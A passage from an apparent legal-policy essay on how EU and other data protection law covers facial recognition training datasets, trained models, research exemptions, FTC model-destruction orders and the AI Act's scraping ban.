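Clearview copies pictures, makes templates and sells searches, so a regulator can pursue one company for all of it. Goldenfein observes that most of the industry divides these tasks among different organisations, and he thinks most dataset makers escape scrutiny as a result. Each organisation can describe just its own part of the process.

| Step | What the body may argue | What a regulator could answer |
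|---|---|---|
| Copying pictures from the web | It names nobody, or it publishes only links to the pictures | A face can identify someone without a name, and choosing the links usually means processing the pictures first |
| Sorting them into a dataset | It does research and makes no templates | It still needs a legal ground and safeguards |
| Training a network | The dataset was already public, and the company identifies nobody | Using the pictures is a separate act of processing |
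| Running the network in a shop | It never held the training pictures | Correct, though it must justify scanning its own customers |

The last column shows that the GDPR covers each step inside the EU. But it does not require any one body to account for the whole chain, so the shop does not have to know whose faces trained its software, and the university does not have to know which shops will use it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, call for a case-by-case analysis of whether organisations that build a training set together share responsibility. The guidelines cover private bodies that train generative models, so a university compiling faces for recognition falls outside them on both counts.

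When several organisations divide the work, this also affects which law applies. A dataset maker in California that copies Europeans' pictures offers them no goods or services. The British courts could at least consider whether Clearview's gallery is related to monitoring people, because a client may use it to investigate someone, but a training set is rarely used to investigate anyone in it. The GDPR may therefore not apply to a foreign dataset maker at all, and this gap in scope would probably be wider than in Clearview's case.

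Two lawsuits in the United States failed because of the same separation. Illinois residents whose pictures were in Diversity in Faces sued Microsoft and Amazon under BIPA because both companies had obtained the dataset from IBM. In October 2022 a federal judge in Washington State ruled for the companies because their staff had downloaded and examined the dataset outside Illinois. The EU's AI Act bans untargeted scraping to build facial recognition databases, but Goldenfein expects the ban to have very little effect on dataset makers, because they produce collections of pictures, not searchable databases of identified people.

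His account explains well why Clearview has attracted the attention of far more regulators than MegaFace has. It is less clear that the law's concepts are to blame, as he believes. European authorities could have asked a European laboratory that used MS-Celeb-1M for its legal ground for doing so. Their failure to ask looks more like a gap in enforcement, since people who do not know they are in a dataset do not complain about it.

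### What researchers may do

Universities made three of the five datasets. The GDPR treats research more leniently than other uses in several ways, provided researchers adopt the safeguards Article 89 requires, such as pseudonymisation.

- Further use of existing data for scientific research automatically counts as compatible with the original purpose.
- The disproportionate-effort exception to individual notice applies to research in particular.
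- Researchers may keep data for longer, and may refuse to erase them if erasure would seriously impair the research.
- EU or national law may allow them to process special category data without consent.

Funta and Kohlenz read the rule on compatibility as binding, so a regulator cannot apply the usual factors to genuine research and find it incompatible. What counts as genuine research is less certain. Under Recital 159, the term should be read broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. Funta and Kohlenz reply that it cannot cover every commercial use of data, or purpose limitation would lose most of its force. Their test is whether the project is meant to produce general knowledge or to act on individuals. A team that trains a network in order to publish findings on how its errors vary with age would pass, while a company preparing a product for shops would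 have difficulty.

Goldenfein describes how companies can still benefit from a research privilege, through a practice that the writer Andy Baio calls data laundering. Academics collect material under an exception for non-commercial research, and a company then trains a product on it. Meta did this with WebVid-10M, a set of video clips that researchers had copied from the picture agency Shutterstock. The example concerns copyright, where the practice has had some success in court. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that LAION, a German non-profit, could rely on the research exception for its huge dataset of links to images, even though companies also used it.

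On paper, data protection law requires each controller to justify its own purpose, so a company that downloads face images from a university cannot rely on the special treatment the law gives the university. But hardly anyone can check, because the people pictured do not know that the university has their photographs, and the university may not know that the company has them.

The privileges do not protect covert filming in the same way, because the exception to the notice rules does not apply to people whom the researcher films directly. A European university that repeated the Duke recordings today would need warning signs, which might change the natural behaviour it wanted to record. Oddly, copying ten million faces from the web is easier to defend under the notice rules than filming 2,700 students.

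Two recent disputes concern the limits of research. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would have changed the definition of scientific research, but the Council removed that change from its first draft, a decision EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The AI Act has separate exemptions for research and for pre-market testing. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, sees no justification for them, according to *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), the law firm Lawgent's outline of a paper it commissioned from him.

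### South Korea's border photographs

Governments hold better face datasets than any university, because they photograph people under controlled conditions and know their identities. In October 2021 the South Korean newspaper *Hankyoreh* reported that the Ministry of Justice had let private companies use travellers' photographs to develop an AI system for identifying and tracking people at airports. Nobody had asked the travellers for consent. The data included about 57.6 million records of Korean citizens and 120 million of foreigners, with details such as nationality, sex and year of birth. A frequent traveller may appear in many of these records.

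In April 2022, the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's data protection authority, announced its ruling that the training was lawful. Immigration law allows the ministry to use biometric data to check travellers' identity, and the Commission considered that developing a better system for those checks served the same purpose. It treated the companies as the ministry's contractors, so giving them the photographs did not count as disclosure to third parties. The only breach it found was that the ministry had not published that it had outsourced the work, for which it fined the ministry 1 million won (about $800). Civic groups then took the matter to the Constitutional Court.

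Under Funta and Kohlenz's approach, checking a traveller's passport and training a network on her photograph are not fully identical purposes, so the ministry would have had to show that they were compatible. It could have argued that the purposes were closely linked, as long as the network was used only at the border. But travellers cannot refuse the photograph, most of them were foreigners with no say in Korean politics, and tracking people through an airport goes beyond confirming who they are. The Commission avoided this comparison by defining the original purpose broadly enough to include training.

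The ruling illustrates a gap in how general data protection law covers facial recognition. Although a general data protection statute applied and a regulator investigated, the principle of purpose limitation still allowed the use of nearly 178 million records. The EU's rules on police biometrics are somewhat tighter, but a European parliament could still try to authorise the same project by statute.

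### Legitimate interests as a ground for training

A private developer cannot rely on immigration law, and asking 100,000 strangers for consent is rarely practical, so it will normally rely on legitimate interests. *Opinion 28/2024*, which the EDPB issued in December 2024 at the request of the Irish data protection authority, explains how this ground applies to AI models. A developer must meet three conditions.

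- Interest: the interest is lawful, clearly stated, and real at the time of the processing. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
- Necessity: the developer cannot reasonably achieve its aim in a less intrusive way, for instance with less personal data.
- Balance: the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the developer's interest. Relevant points include the source of the data, people's relationship with the developer, whether they know that their data are online, and the later uses of the model.

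According to the opinion, measures that go beyond what the law already requires can tip the balance in a developer's favor. The developer might, for example, let people object without giving reasons, or wait for some time between collecting the data and training on them.

A company that wants to train a network on ten million web photographs of 100,000 people can easily state its interest in doing so, but showing that the photographs are necessary is harder. Each person contributes about 100 photographs, or 0.001% of the total, and the network would work just as well without any one person's. The company needs photographs of a great many people, but not of any particular person. The best conclusion is that it should remove anyone who asks, because removing one person barely reduces the network's accuracy.

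Synthetic faces are a possible alternative to real ones, and the EDPB draft on scraping recommends that developers consider synthetic data before they collect real data. In 2022, Microsoft researchers published DigiFace-1M, a dataset of about 1.2 million computer-generated images of 110,000 invented people. A network trained on it reached 96% accuracy on the Labeled Faces in the Wild test, while networks trained on real web photographs exceeded 99%. Whether synthetic data is as effective as real data depends on the product, because this difference matters less in a photo album than in police work.

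The balancing test suits facial recognition less well. It compares the developer's interest with the interests of the people in the training data. Those people have some reason to complain, since the company took their pictures without asking and may keep or lose them. But the people whom police wrongly stop, or whom a government recognises at a protest, may never have appeared in a training picture. The opinion allows a regulator to consider some of these harms by looking at what the model will do after training, but the regulator must then count harm to strangers as a reason for protecting the people pictured.

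The opinion also leaves out special category data and the compatibility of purposes, both of which are central to training on faces. A facial recognition developer can follow the opinion's three steps and still not know whether Article 9 forbids the training.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

A German court applied the opinion five months later. Meta planned to train its AI models from 27 May 2025 on what adult users of Facebook and Instagram had posted publicly. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it, and on 23 May the court refused. The decision came in urgent proceedings, so the court examined the facts only briefly.

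The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that nothing less intrusive would work as well, because training takes huge quantities of data that nobody can fully anonymise. In the balancing test, it counted in Meta's favour that the company used only posts that search engines could already find, had announced its plan in 2024, had told users how to object, and removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. The judges knew that the posts would contain sensitive data, including data about people who had no account. They held that Article 9 did not block the training unless such a person had asked for her data to be removed. They took this reasoning from the way the Court of Justice had treated search engines.

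That part of the ruling is open to doubt. In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a controller collects a set of data as a whole and cannot separate the items, the ban applies even if only one item is sensitive. The Court was more lenient with search engines because the public needs them to find information, and it is not obvious that chatbots deserve the same treatment.

Even if the Cologne court was right, a facial recognition developer would gain less from the ruling than Meta did. The developer of MegaFace had no relationship with the people pictured and could not notify them through an app. It also could not remove the identifiers by blurring the faces, because the network has to learn from those faces and the dataset would be useless without them.

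### The Digital Omnibus and AI training

The Commission meant its Digital Omnibus proposal to settle the question by legislation. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have confirmed that controllers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. A new exception in Article 9 would have covered sensitive data that end up in training sets. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* lists biometric data among these sensitive data.

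Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states' draft of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed Article 88c. Latvia had objected, in comments collected by the Council of the EU, that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. By September the Irish presidency had brought the idea back as Article 88bis. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions, urged governments to reject it, but they adopted it on 21 October.

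According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council's text lets a controller process personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply whichever legal ground the controller uses. Sensitive data may be in the training data only incidentally and as a residue, and the controller must not have collected them on purpose. The controller must delete any it finds or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

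Ministers defended the package as a whole on economic grounds. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, said it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, makes a more specific case for the Commission's version. It argues that companies have hesitated to train models in Europe because nobody could be sure that legitimate interests would suffice, and that a written rule removes that doubt.

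Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, called the Council's text "nothing but a digital expropriation of Europeans". In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that companies will automatically have an overriding interest whenever they use data in the context of AI. The rule would cover people who were never customers, and posts they wrote decades ago. The organisation also argues that the promised safeguards add nothing, because Article 21 and the general duty to take protective measures already apply.

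noyb is right about the safeguards, at least for processing based on legitimate interests. Under Article 21 a person has to object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the controller can refuse if it has compelling reasons. The Commission's proposal had offered an unconditional right to object, which would have protected people better at little cost to developers. The claim that AI training becomes automatically lawful goes too far. KIberblick notes that the balancing test remains, because it is part of the legal ground to which the article refers. A regulator could still decide that a particular face dataset fails the balance, though the developer's lawyers would argue that legislators had already approved training in general.

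In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need for the rule because controllers can already rely on legitimate interests, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Lokke Moerel once wrote that purpose limitation would have to go, but White cites her view that the Commission's version of the rule creates more problems than it solves.

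Parliament's position on the text is due in February 2027. Stroebele Romero (2026) wrote in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

### Whether a face dataset can be incidental

The exception for sensitive data would hardly ever help a developer who builds a dataset to train facial recognition. Either the training falls outside Article 9, so the developer does not need the exception, or it falls under Article 9 and the developer does not qualify for it.

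Training arguably falls outside the special rules for biometric data used to identify people uniquely. The software makes a template of each face and compares it with others, which is specific technical processing. But the labels already show which pictures belong to the same person, and the developer computes the templates to correct the network and then discards them. On this argument, the developer is not processing anyone's data for the purpose of identifying them uniquely. The argument is stronger here than for the survey tablets in Australian shops, because the tablets did check whether the same person had come back. If a court accepts it, a developer needs only legitimate interests as a legal ground, and Article 88bis would make that ground easier to defend.

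A regulator could answer that the network learns to tell each person in the dataset apart from the others, and that the training serves identification. On that reading, Article 9 applies, and the ten million labelled faces are sensitive data. They could not count as a residue, because the developer set out to collect them. The duty to delete sensitive data on discovery would mean deleting the dataset. IBM's skin colour labels, if they reveal racial origin, could not count as a residue either, since IBM added them deliberately.

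The exception fits a different kind of collection, in which a company copies billions of pictures of all kinds to train an image generator. Some will show a patient in a hospital bed or a family at prayer, though the company did not look for these pictures and cannot easily find them all. If it later publishes the collection, another company can run a face detector over it, keep the portraits and train a recognition network on them. The Council's text would forbid the first company to pass on sensitive pictures that it has found but cannot delete. An ordinary portrait is not sensitive data until someone makes a template from it, so this condition would not stop the company from passing it on.

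## Control over a model once it is trained

Once a company has trained a face recognition network, it can delete every photograph it used and keep the network. It can copy, sell or publish the network, and whoever receives it can recognise people who never appeared in those photographs. Data protection law gives people fairly clear rights over the photographs but much less clear rights over the network. Most of the people the network will recognise have no rights over it until someone photographs or films them.

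### When weights are personal data

During training, a network usually has an extra final layer with one entry for each person in the training set. The developer uses this layer to measure the network's mistakes and removes it afterwards. The remaining parameters, or weights, convert any cropped face into a template.

The model's weights are too small to hold copies of all its training photographs. Forty million weights of four bytes each take up 160 megabytes, while four million cropped colour images take up about 150 gigabytes before compression. But the weights may retain traces of particular people, and the GDPR applies to the weights only if they do.

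Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators must decide this case by case. Some models exist to give out data about the people they learned from, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, and these are never anonymous. A face recognition network is different, because its makers want it to compare strangers. To accept that such a model is anonymous, a regulator must find two risks insignificant:

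- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the weights;
- that someone could obtain such data, deliberately or by accident, by using the model.

The regulator has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The risks must be insignificant for each person in the training set, not just low on average. A model that anyone can download needs tougher testing than one that only employees can reach. The developer must document its tests, and if the regulator is not convinced by the documents, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule.

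For faces, the test for the second risk makes sense only if it counts information that training left in the model. If someone submits a new photograph of Ana, the woman in the earlier examples, the network returns her template, which is information about her. But it would do this even if the developer had never held her picture. To apply the test, a regulator needs to know what attackers can recover from the model.

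### What attackers can recover

Staab and colleagues distinguish attacks that detect whether someone's data was used to train a model from attacks that reconstruct the data. Detection is the better-studied risk for the kind of network that shops and police use. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 face recognition networks and found that templates from different photographs of the same person tend to be more similar to each other if the network was trained on that person. An auditor can look for this difference with a few pictures of the person and no access to the weights.

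The table shows results for the networks trained longest. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the test always ranks a person from the training set above someone who was not in it.

| People in the training set | Best single measurement | Four measurements combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
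| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

MS-Celeb-1M contained about 100,000 people, so the last row is the most relevant to widely used networks. Even a score of 0.80 is weak evidence about one person. Suppose 100,000 people ask whether a company trained on their faces, and it did for 1,000 of them. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that finds 500 of the 1,000 also flags about 11,600 of the others, so only 4% of the people flagged were in the training set. The kind of photograph also matters. Öztürk and Marcel calculated that comparing side views with frontal pictures could shift the score by 0.26, more than the 0.21 that training added at 100,000 people.

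Reconstruction can work much better against a different kind of model. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked classifiers that sort faces into a fixed list of people. With full access to an unprotected model, they produced images that separate software recognised as the intended person in up to 97% of cases on one collection of faces and 70% on another. These classifiers keep the final layer that developers remove from deployed recognition networks, so the figures do not apply to those networks. But the experiment supports the EDPB's warning that passing a test proves resistance only to the attacks in the test. One defence limited recognisable reconstructions to 10.5% under the standard attack, but a modified attack raised the figure to 69%.

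Training on synthetic faces does not necessarily remove the link to real people, because many face generators learned from real photographs. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) examined 11 recognition networks, each trained on a different synthetic dataset. They identified the synthetic dataset in all 11 cases and, choosing among seven candidates, a real dataset behind the generator in six. The second result is weaker than it looks, because only two of the seven candidates were sources for these generators, and someone who knew that would expect about six correct answers from guessing between the two at random. Identifying a dataset also does not identify anyone in it.

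On this evidence, the weights of a network trained on a thousand people are probably personal data, but a developer has a decent argument that the weights of one trained on hundreds of thousands are not. One of Öztürk and Marcel's designs had an error rate of 34% on an ethnically balanced test when trained on 1,000 people, and under 3% when trained on 100,000. The networks that reveal least about their training data are therefore also the most useful for surveillance, and the GDPR is least likely to cover their sale.

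### If the training was unlawful

According to the EDPB, if a developer trained its network without any legal ground, the consequences for later use of the model depend on whether its weights still contain personal data and on who uses it.

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The weights contain personal data and the developer uses them | Case by case. The unlawful training weighs against the developer if it relies on legitimate interests |
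| The weights contain personal data and another company uses them | That company should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach |
| The weights are anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to the model itself. Any faces it later processes are judged separately |

A shop that buys a network would have to check whether it was trained lawfully, and the check would have to be more thorough the greater the risk to the people in the training data. The shop could not rely solely on the supplier's declaration under the EU's AI Act that the product complies with data protection law. But if the supplier can show that the weights are anonymous, unlawful training does not by itself make the shop's use of them unlawful.

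Regulators can still fine the developer for the original training or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If erasing part of a dataset is impossible, they can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that this is proportionate. They may consider that the developer could retrain the model instead. The EDPB allows such measures even where the developer later made the model anonymous, so a regulator could arguably order the developer to destroy anonymous weights. Regulators would find it much harder to act against a customer that already has a copy, because the GDPR would not cover the copy.

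### What erasure cannot undo

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a company erase data it has processed unlawfully. If a woman finds 100 photographs of herself in a training set and has them deleted, the trained network's weights don't change unless the developer also retrains it. Retraining without her photographs removes any trace of her, but the new network will recognise her almost as well as the old one did.

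| Remedy | Trace of her in the weights | Can the network still recognise her? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete her photographs | Remains | Yes | None for the developer |
| Retrain without them | Gone | Yes | Customers must rebuild their galleries |
| Machine unlearning | Reduced or gone, depending on the method | Yes | Hard to verify from outside |
| Destroy the model | Gone | Not with this model | The company may have another |

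The cost of retraining is a weaker excuse for face recognition than for large language models, since Öztürk and Marcel trained 180 networks for a single paper. Switching to the new network is more inconvenient than training it, because its templates generally cannot be compared with the old ones and every customer has to make new templates from the photographs in its gallery. A customer that followed the minimisation principle and kept only templates would have to photograph everyone again.

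Machine unlearning tries to remove particular data without repeating all the training. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. Suppose a developer divides data on 100,000 people into 20 groups of 5,000. When one person asks for erasure, the developer retrains one model, which is 5% of the work. If 50 people ask at once, their data will on average be spread over 18 or 19 groups, so the developer must retrain almost every model. Division may also create a risk, because each model learns from only 5,000 people, and Öztürk and Marcel found detection nearly perfect at 10,000 or fewer.

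Other methods adjust the existing weights so that the network behaves roughly as if it had never processed the data. They are quicker, but a regulator can hardly check them by inspecting the resulting model. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training on different datasets can produce the same weights, so the weights alone cannot prove that a developer removed someone's data. The regulator would have to audit the process the developer used to remove it.

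Unlearning can help someone who fears that an attacker will find out she was in a dataset, but not someone who does not want to be recognised in the street.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required more than the deletion of photographs. Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo storage app called Ever. It told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photographs unless they switched the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most of them. Between 2017 and 2019 the company combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public datasets to develop its own recognition technology. It sold the technology to businesses, and NBC News reported in 2019 that it had also offered it to police and the military.

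The FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum in January 2021 and made it final that May. The company paid no fine, but it had to delete the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, the templates of users who had not agreed to face recognition, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

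By the time of the settlement, the company had closed the app and renamed itself Paravision. It said the recognition model it had released in September 2020 used no data from Ever users. It therefore lost the old model but stayed in business with the new one. Removing the direct benefit of the deception was a sensible remedy for deceived users, but the order did little for people whom Paravision's customers might scan.

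In December 2023 the FTC settled with Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain whose staff had confronted customers over false matches. Besides the five-year ban on using the technology, the chain had to delete the images it had collected for face recognition, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and tell outside companies that had received them to do the same. Rite Aid had bought its software from suppliers, so the order mainly affected its gallery of suspected troublemakers. It affected a supplier's model only if the supplier had trained it on Rite Aid's pictures. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the ban no longer covers any shops.

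The FTC has also used the remedy outside face recognition. In 2022 it required the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to destroy algorithms built on children's data, and it imposed similar duties on the doorbell maker Ring in 2023 and the software company Avast in 2024. In its next face recognition case, brought against the supplier IntelliVision in December 2024, the FTC did not order any model destroyed. IntelliVision had claimed that it trained its software on millions of faces, but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people, and the FTC ordered it to stop making unsupported claims.

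The FTC issues these orders in response to deception or unfair treatment of consumers. If Everalbum had openly told users in 2017 that it would train a commercial recognition system on their photographs, the FTC would have had a much weaker case, regardless of what Everalbum's customers did with the system. The remedy also works only while the company controls the copies of the model.

### Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal

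The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want to restrict models before they change hands. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, start with a hospital that trains a model to detect depression from recordings of its patients' voices. The patients agreed to this because it might improve treatment. An insurance company could obtain the same capability in two ways:

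- The hospital sells or gives it the model, and the insurer runs the model on recordings of people who telephone about a policy.
- The hospital passes on the patients' data in anonymised form, and the insurer trains a model of its own.

The GDPR does not restrict either transfer if the weights and the data are truly anonymous. It applies again when the insurer assesses a particular caller, but by then the insurer has the model, and a caller who needs insurance can hardly refuse to be assessed. The two authors told heise online, in *AI models*, that a company already sells software that is supposed to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices.

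Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. Purpose limitation for models would allow anyone to train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Purpose limitation for training datasets would allow a developer to train on a dataset only if it can prove why the data was originally collected, and only if the training and the use of the model follow those purposes. This rule would also apply to anonymous data. They call the duty to trace the data's origin backward accountability, and they want it to still apply after any number of transfers.

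The proposal aims to make everyone who develops or reuses a model accountable for the purposes it serves, to let supervisory authorities oversee reuse even where no personal data are involved, and to limit harm to individuals and society, including discrimination against people who were never in the training data. The last aim is the main departure from the GDPR's purpose limitation, which protects the people whom the data are about. Mühlhoff argues that a model can violate someone's privacy by predicting facts about her, even if nobody leaks or steals her data. In the authors' view, possessing such a model gives a company power over anyone it might assess, so the law should control possession before the model is used.

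Everyone who trains or reuses a model would have to check that its purpose fits the data and assess in advance how others might misuse it, including for purposes the developer never intended. If they identify a high-risk reuse, they would also have to register the model in a public database. In a talk with the same title as the article, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) considered using the database that the AI Act sets up.

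### Phone users and a street camera

Suppose a phone maker asks its customers for selfies to improve face unlocking, and 200,000 agree. It trains a network on the selfies, then deletes them. Two years later it sells the network's weights to a firm that scans shopping streets for private clients, and the firm can use the network unchanged.

| Person | How the sale affects her | Her rights under the GDPR |
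|---|---|---|
| A customer who gave selfies and never passes the cameras | The company used her help for something she had not agreed to | Over her selfies until the company deletes them, and over the weights only if they still contain her data |
| A passer-by who gave nothing | Cameras scan her face and may match it wrongly | Against the firm that scans her, but none over how the phone maker trained or sold the network |

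A customer who also passes the cameras has both sets of rights, but they are separate. Her consent to the training does not allow the street firm to scan her, and withdrawing that consent would not stop the cameras.

Whether the phone maker has broken the law depends on when it decided to sell the model. The EDPB expects developers to explain during development what a model is for and whether they intend to sell it. If the company already planned the sale while training the model, it used the selfies for a purpose it had hidden from its customers. If the idea came two years later and the weights are anonymous, the training was lawful and the GDPR does not cover the sale. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these cases apart, since the only evidence may be in the company's internal documents.

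Purpose limitation for models would forbid the sale in both cases, because unlocking phones and scanning streets are different purposes. A regulator would need to compare the two purposes, but would not have to find out what the company had intended or test whether the weights contained traces of anyone's data.

The rule for datasets adds less here than in the hospital example. A hospital may be able to anonymise medical records and still train on them, but the phone maker cannot do this with selfies, so the GDPR would already apply if it sold them. The rule would matter if the company used the selfies to train a generator and then sold a million artificial faces. The buyer would then have to find out why the original selfies were collected. The experiment by Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggests that an auditor could at least check which synthetic dataset a network was trained on.

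### Objections and replies

The proposal is hard to apply to general-purpose models because they have no single purpose. "Comparing faces" would permit almost any use, while "unlocking this model of phone" might forbid its maker to use the network in a laptop. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that wide reuse is the danger, so powerful models that allow high-risk uses need registration and supervision. This doesn't settle how broadly a purpose should be defined. On their project page, they require only that a dataset's original purpose be "compatible" with the model's purpose, which would permit the use in a laptop. But they criticise the GDPR's compatibility test because controllers apply its vague factors themselves. Their version would improve on it only if a regulator decided what was compatible, at least for the riskier models.

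The rule also does not address a purpose that was bad from the start. A company that copies faces from the web to build a surveillance product has the same purpose throughout. It would still need a legal ground for copying the faces, but purpose limitation for models would not stop it. Ruschemeier partly answers this in the interview with heise online, where she says that society must decide democratically which purposes are good and prohibit some of them. Such a ban on particular uses would apply whether or not a model had changed hands.

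Tracing the origin of data costs money, which would be hardest on small developers. Ruschemeier wants large technology companies to train only on data whose source they know and can prove, though she is "not particularly hopeful". She also accepts that datasets are harder to regulate than models, since the state must justify any restriction on anonymous data and cannot presume that such data cause harm. She argues that models are easier to control because they cannot suddenly appear everywhere without the necessary infrastructure. This argument is stronger for large language models than for face recognition, where a research institute can train dozens of networks. For faces, the cost of tracing depends largely on how many times the data have changed hands. The phone maker knows exactly where its selfies came from, while a laboratory with a relabelled copy of an old web dataset may never find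 out why each picture was first taken.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and a stated purpose may restrain only people who already intend to obey it. One proposal would let developers publish models but would bind everyone who used or republished one to its stated purpose. A developer whose model allows high-risk reuse would first need an authority's permission. The authority could instead require hosted access, under which the developer keeps the weights and approved users send it data to process. The proposal does not address a drawback of hosting facial recognition, which is that a shop would have to send pictures of its customers to the developer, whereas a shop with its own copy of the network could process them on the premises. Hosting would therefore give the developer more control over its customers but also a large collection of faces. None of these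 rules would recall the recognition networks that people have already downloaded.

A defender of existing law can argue that the GDPR already governs each use of a model, and that in the EDPB's view the street firm would need explicit consent from everyone it scans. If regulators enforced this, a passer-by in the EU would not need another rule on how the firm got its network. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that rights against each use come too late and depend too much on individuals. A single violation is often minor and hard to prove, few people go to court, and those who need a job or a flat may have to consent. They also doubt that consent or objection is the right tool when one person's decision to contribute data affects everyone else.

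The proposal is strongest where the buyer is outside the EU. The GDPR may not apply to a firm that scans streets in a country without comparable law, but a European regulator could stop the phone maker from selling to it. One order against a seller could also prevent hundreds of deployments that regulators would otherwise have to investigate one by one. However, the street firm could still buy a network from someone who had trained it for surveillance from the start, just as Paravision replaced the model it had built on Ever users' photographs. The proposal would stop phone users' selfies from being used for a purpose they never agreed to, but it would protect people in the street only if networks suited to surveillance became hard to get elsewhere.

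## Rules written for biometric systems and which gaps they close

Purpose limitation for models is still a proposal, but several legislatures and regulators have already adopted rules specifically for biometric systems. These rules specify practices, places or crimes, so an operator has less room to argue about what is "necessary". The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed, and it applies in addition to the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive.

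### The AI Act's ban on scraping

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act has forbidden anyone to market or use AI tools that build or enlarge facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from websites or CCTV recordings. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains the main terms but does not bind courts.

- Untargeted: the tool takes in whatever faces it finds. Looking for pictures of one fugitive, or of a group defined in advance, is targeted and therefore allowed. Scraping one group after another until the result is the same as taking everyone is not.
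- Database: any collection organised for rapid search by computer, even a temporary one. It is enough that someone can use it for facial recognition.
- AI system: the ban does not apply if no AI is involved in the scraping.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's ban on untargeted scraping of facial images has no exemption for the police. The ban also applies without weighing the scraper's interests against other people's rights. The Commission adds that no legal ground under the GDPR could justify such scraping. A company in Clearview's position can therefore no longer hope to persuade a lenient regulator that it has a legitimate interest.

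The ban does little about Clearview itself. The AI Act covers a foreign company if it supplies its system in the EU or if the system's output is used there, but Clearview says it has no clients in the EU, and the output of a police search in Denver is used in Denver. The GDPR probably reaches further because of its rule on monitoring. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but an authority would find them as hard to collect as Clearview's existing fines.

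Only data protection law applies to databases that scrapers built before February 2025 and no longer expand. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible gap where police use such a database, or one built outside the EU, though it thinks the Law Enforcement Directive's strict necessity test would normally prevent this. That is plausible, but relying on the test brings back the case-by-case assessment that the ban was meant to replace.

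Whether German plans to let police search the internet for a suspect's face are lawful depends on what counts as a targeted search and what counts as a database. The European Commission regards a search of the internet for one person's face as targeted, and doubts that the matches form a database. However, Dirk Lewandowski, a search engine researcher in Hamburg, concluded in a 2025 opinion for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that such a search is not feasible unless someone has first collected and indexed the faces. If he is right, the police would need a prohibited database to carry out the search, even though the search itself is permitted.

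### Whether the ban misses dataset makers

Goldenfein predicted in *Privacy’s Loose Grip on Facial Recognition* that the ban would hardly affect dataset makers, and the Commission's guidelines largely confirm this. They exclude from the ban collections used to train or test AI models "where the persons are not identified", and scraping for generators that produce fictitious faces.

MegaFace, the collection of Flickr photographs, would probably have fallen outside the rule on the first ground. MS-Celeb-1M is a harder case because its ten million pictures were sorted by person and showed public figures whose identities were known. Its makers worked from a list of celebrities, so they could have argued that they were scraping pictures of a group defined in advance. A regulator could reply that a list of 100,000 people is too long to count as targeted.

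Suppose a company downloads a copy of such a dataset and turns it into a gallery, a searchable database of 100,000 known people. At the 1.2 seconds per picture that *CipherFace* reported, processing ten million pictures would take 139 days on one computer, or less than a day and a half on a hundred. The company could say that it had scraped nothing, and the dataset's maker could say that it had built no recognition database. The guidelines warn against evading the ban step by step, but their example is a single scraper working in stages, not two organisations dividing the work.

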